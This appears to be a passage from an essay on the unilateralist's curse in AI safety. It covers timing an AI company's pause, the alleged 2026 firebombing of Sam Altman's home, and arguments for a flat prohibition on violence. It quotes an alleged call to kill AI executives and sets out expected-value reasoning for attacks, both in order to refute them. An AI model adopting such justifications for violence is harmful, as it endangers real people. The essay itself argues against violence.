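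Plan C is also hard to time. Suppose a company can predict when its systems will become dangerous with a typical error of three months. If it plans to stop two months before the predicted date, it will stop too late 25% of the time. If it plans to stop four months before, the risk falls to 9%, but the company will have to do more of its safety work on weaker systems that may not show the same faults. The faster the takeoff, the more harm each week of error can do. A company that expects a fast takeoff will therefore see a lead as more valuable, but should also expect it to be harder to use.

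Some forms of stopping are still drastic. A company that dismissed its researchers and deleted its models could not easily start again, and if it had been much more careful than its rivals, its exit might leave everyone permanently worse off. The same is true of a mass resignation by safety staff. Irving's plan avoids most of this harm by keeping the company together.

A company can end a short pause, so it needs much less confidence to start one than to build a superintelligence before anyone else in the hope of making it safe. Only strong evidence that a more dangerous rival would otherwise finish first could change that.

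A company can make a pause safer and more persuasive by publishing its conditions. It could state which work has stopped, when it will review the decision, what its rivals would have to do for the pause to continue, and which outsiders will check. A rival would then know that if it paused too, it would not be pausing alone. Observers could tell whether the company was trying to influence the industry or fixing a problem after an accident, and the company would find it harder to end the pause quietly when a competitor released something impressive.

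A rival might do just enough to meet such conditions, or use the review date to plan when to speed up its own work. The pausing company might also feel obliged to resume on that date even if its research had uncovered a new danger. It can avoid this by making rivals' behaviour a reason to review the pause and requiring itself to pass separate safety tests before training again. A publicly traded company could also put the conditions in its filings to investors, where a false account of the pause would carry a legal risk.

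## Violence by individuals

Most people who expect an imminent takeoff cannot pause an AI company or stop a training run. Those who want to act usually protest, campaign or change jobs. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a young man of trying to kill the head of OpenAI.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about four in the morning, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Nobody was injured in either incident. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and the authorities allege that he was responsible for both.

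The main evidence of a motive is a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that its first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it, he allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, admitted trying to kill one chief executive and asked others to join him. The Associated Press reports that he also discussed "our impending extinction" and wrote that he must "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

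His alleged earlier posts show similar fears. He had belonged for about two years to a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause advanced AI development. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes how his tone hardened. He discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

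California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other offences. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Newsday (2026) reports that his public defender attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. In July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At the time of the July hearing, no court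 had decided whether the allegations were true.

It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call may have had an innocent explanation.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a shooting at Altman's house. They were soon released pending further investigation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and an OpenAI spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had targeted the house. None of this links the shooting to beliefs about AI.

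There is also little evidence about other threats. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco office in 2025 after a threat from someone once linked to an anti-AI group, but gives no motive. The April attack is a much clearer case of alleged violence by someone who feared imminent extinction, but one case cannot show how common such violence is.

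### One person among millions

Almost anyone could attack another person, so N in the model of the curse is close to the whole adult population. Violence can therefore happen even if nearly everyone rejects it. Suppose that each year one adult in 100 million decides that violence against AI developers is justified and acts on it. In a country of 260 million adults, the chance that at least one person does so in a given year is 93%. To bring the chance below 5%, the rate would have to fall to about one in five billion.

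These figures are illustrative, but they show why one attack reveals very little about the views of others who share the attacker's fears. A movement could have one violent supporter even if almost all the others were peaceful. An expert quoted by KRDO says it is "not unusual" for movements to "produce a radical flank". Efforts to discourage violence are still worthwhile, because stopping nine out of ten would-be attackers would reduce the yearly chance of an attack in the example from 93% to 23%.

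Belief in a deadline makes the problem worse. Someone who thinks only months remain sees little value in a petition or a new law. The threat of prison may also deter much less, because a person who expects everyone to be dead in two years expects to serve at most two years of a life sentence.

The unilateralist's curse explains only part of such violence. Actors in the model reason soundly but make random errors, so they would not take a harmful step if they estimated its effects accurately. A person in acute psychosis may be unable to use an accurate estimate. Others may want revenge or attention, and an attacker who wants fame can benefit from the act even if it does not help humanity.

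Belief and distress can also be hard to separate. If both the prosecution and the defence are broadly right, Moreno-Gama sincerely feared extinction and was seriously ill. Mowshowitz points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows how much PauseAI's language influenced Moreno-Gama and how much his existing fear led him to join its server. Most people who fear AI, and most people with a mental illness, never attack anyone.

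### Why groups that share the fear condemned the attack

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment, and said everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in the *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

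Opponents of violence also argue that it would fail. The forum post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* maintains that violence would increase the danger from AI. Safety advocates can compete with companies in research and argument, but governments and companies would easily defeat them in a physical conflict. AI development is also spread across many places. *Taking political violence seriously*, another forum post, accepts that other researchers would replace any who quit. It concludes that individual violence is at best a useless tragedy and at worst a disaster for the movement.

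The April attack quickly became a distraction for peaceful campaigners. Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune that she was travelling to Washington to prepare for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and that people were asking her about the attack when she landed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence.

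Violence could also make it harder for companies to cooperate with their critics. Outside evaluators need access to offices and staff, and worried employees need to be able to talk to outsiders. A company that fears for its employees' lives has good reason to hide where they work and to distrust strangers. Critch objected to planning a pivotal act on similar grounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants governments to restrict AI by law and admits that this means using force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he distinguishes such force from "individual outbursts of violence". He describes a draft treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He wants the force behind the law to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company can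 avoid legal force by complying with the law, but it cannot know what would satisfy everyone who might attack it out of fear.

These arguments do not reach everyone who might become violent. Someone who attacks a company after losing a job, for example, may never have heard of PauseAI. Transformer contrasts the condemnation from people who work on AI safety with the jokes and approval others posted on Instagram and Reddit. Mowshowitz expects that, over several years, most concern about violence related to AI will have nothing to do with extinction.

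### A flat prohibition or a judgment in each case

Voting and consultation cannot restrain a person who keeps a plan secret. In theory, such a person could still correct for the curse by noticing that millions of others have had the same opportunity and almost none have taken it. But this requires reflecting calmly on one's own fallibility, which someone who is desperate or ill is unlikely to do. A rule is more likely to restrain the person if they accepted it long before the crisis and can follow it without calculating.

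Mowshowitz proposes such a rule. He rejects political violence and threats of it with "no exceptions", and says it would be immoral even if it worked. The alternative, weighing the likely benefit and harm in each case, could go wrong. Transformer describes how a radicalised believer might see an attack as the lesser of two evils, as in the trolley problem, where someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

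Unlike the person at the lever in the puzzle, an attacker does not know what the attack will do. Suppose someone thinks that a killing has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people. By that estimate, the expected benefit is 8,000 lives. If the killing also has a two-in-a-million chance of causing the same catastrophe, perhaps by discrediting the people who could have prevented it, the result is an expected net loss of 8,000 lives. No one can measure chances this small, so the answer depends almost entirely on the attacker's guesses.

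A norm against violence has to work for everyone who might use it, even if a careful person might be able to imagine a case in which following it would be a mistake. If the norm permitted violence whenever the stakes seemed high enough, the person most likely to claim the exception would be the one who most overestimated the danger, the effect of the attack, or both.

People who want faster AI could claim the same exception. Mowshowitz writes that some of them have called for violence against opponents of AI, arguing that delay is murder because AI could cure diseases. If belief in enormous stakes were enough to justify an attack, each side could justify attacking the other.

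A prohibition based only on the claim that violence is ineffective is also weak, because it won't restrain someone who is sure their attack will work. Mowshowitz explains that people often stress ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. That makes sense in a debate among reasonable people, but the rare person who might attack someone may also need to hear that violence is wrong.

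Some critics claim that people who warn of extinction would be bombing data centres if they believed their own warnings, and that their restraint proves they are insincere or cowardly. Mowshowitz replies that a person can want to do only what is moral, or only what is effective, however high the stakes. The taunt is also dangerous, because a frightened person may take it to mean that violence is the only honest response to the fear.

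A more serious objection comes from history. One reader of Mowshowitz's post replied that violence helped to found nearly every state, and that people sometimes need it to resist a corrupt one. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites Parliament's war against Charles I of England. On this view, Parliament's force was legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was violating, not because Parliament was part of the state. The example makes it harder to argue that only governments can use force legitimately. But Parliament's members debated and voted, so the war is not a precedent for a person who has consulted nobody.

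A flat prohibition can also help the people around a potential attacker, because they can intervene without first judging the person's arguments. The forum post *You can't trust violence* describes how its author telephoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after indicating that he might become violent towards OpenAI. The caller left the companies to assess the danger.

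Such warnings depend on someone noticing a sign. PauseAI says that Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on its server and that none explicitly called for violence, though its moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. The group also argues that peaceful movements protect the public, because without them frightened people would be isolated and nobody would urge restraint. Nobody can count the people a movement has calmed, and the April case is weak evidence for or against the argument. Moreno-Gama had access to the server for two years, but PauseAI says he attended no events and joined no campaigns.

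### Warnings and their most extreme hearers

People who speak about AI in public usually choose their words for a typical listener, but a warning that reaches ten million people will also reach some who are desperate or unwell. Hearing that little time remains might lead a typical listener to write to a legislator, but it might convince an extreme one that legislators are now useless.

Mowshowitz thinks speakers should avoid some language even where they consider it accurate, such as calling people who build AI "murderers" or "evil", or claiming that the companies brought an attack on themselves. But he defends statements of cause and effect that the speaker believes, such as the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. An accusation of murder, unlike a warning about consequences, identifies someone to punish.

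One reader of the post found this distinction unconvincing, because the law holds drunk drivers responsible for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. The comparison is useful, but a warning about a real danger may save lives, whereas drunk driving benefits nobody. It is also much harder to show that a particular warning caused a particular attack than to show that a drunk driver caused a death.

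Speakers who warn of a deadline can reduce the risk of encouraging desperation without hiding what they believe. They can give a probability, explain what evidence would change it, say what lawful action could still help, and mention that past forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. These details make the warning more accurate, although a person in crisis may ignore them.

Some people want warnings about human extinction from AI to stop. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who said that those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to violence. Mowshowitz objects that such demands ignore whether the idea is true. If it is, the public needs to hear it in order to demand laws that might prevent the disaster. Open debate also gives frightened people a chance to hear why the idea is false, if it is. Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research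 Institute, who denies that talking about extinction incites violence, because "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

A ban on alarming statements would also have to cover the AI companies, whose leaders have issued some of the best-known warnings. Hours after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

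Publishers can withhold other information with much less harm. Mowshowitz criticises the *San Francisco Standard*'s coverage of the shooting, which, according to a post he quotes, included Altman's address and a photograph of the house. Readers could understand the news and the debate about AI without either detail.
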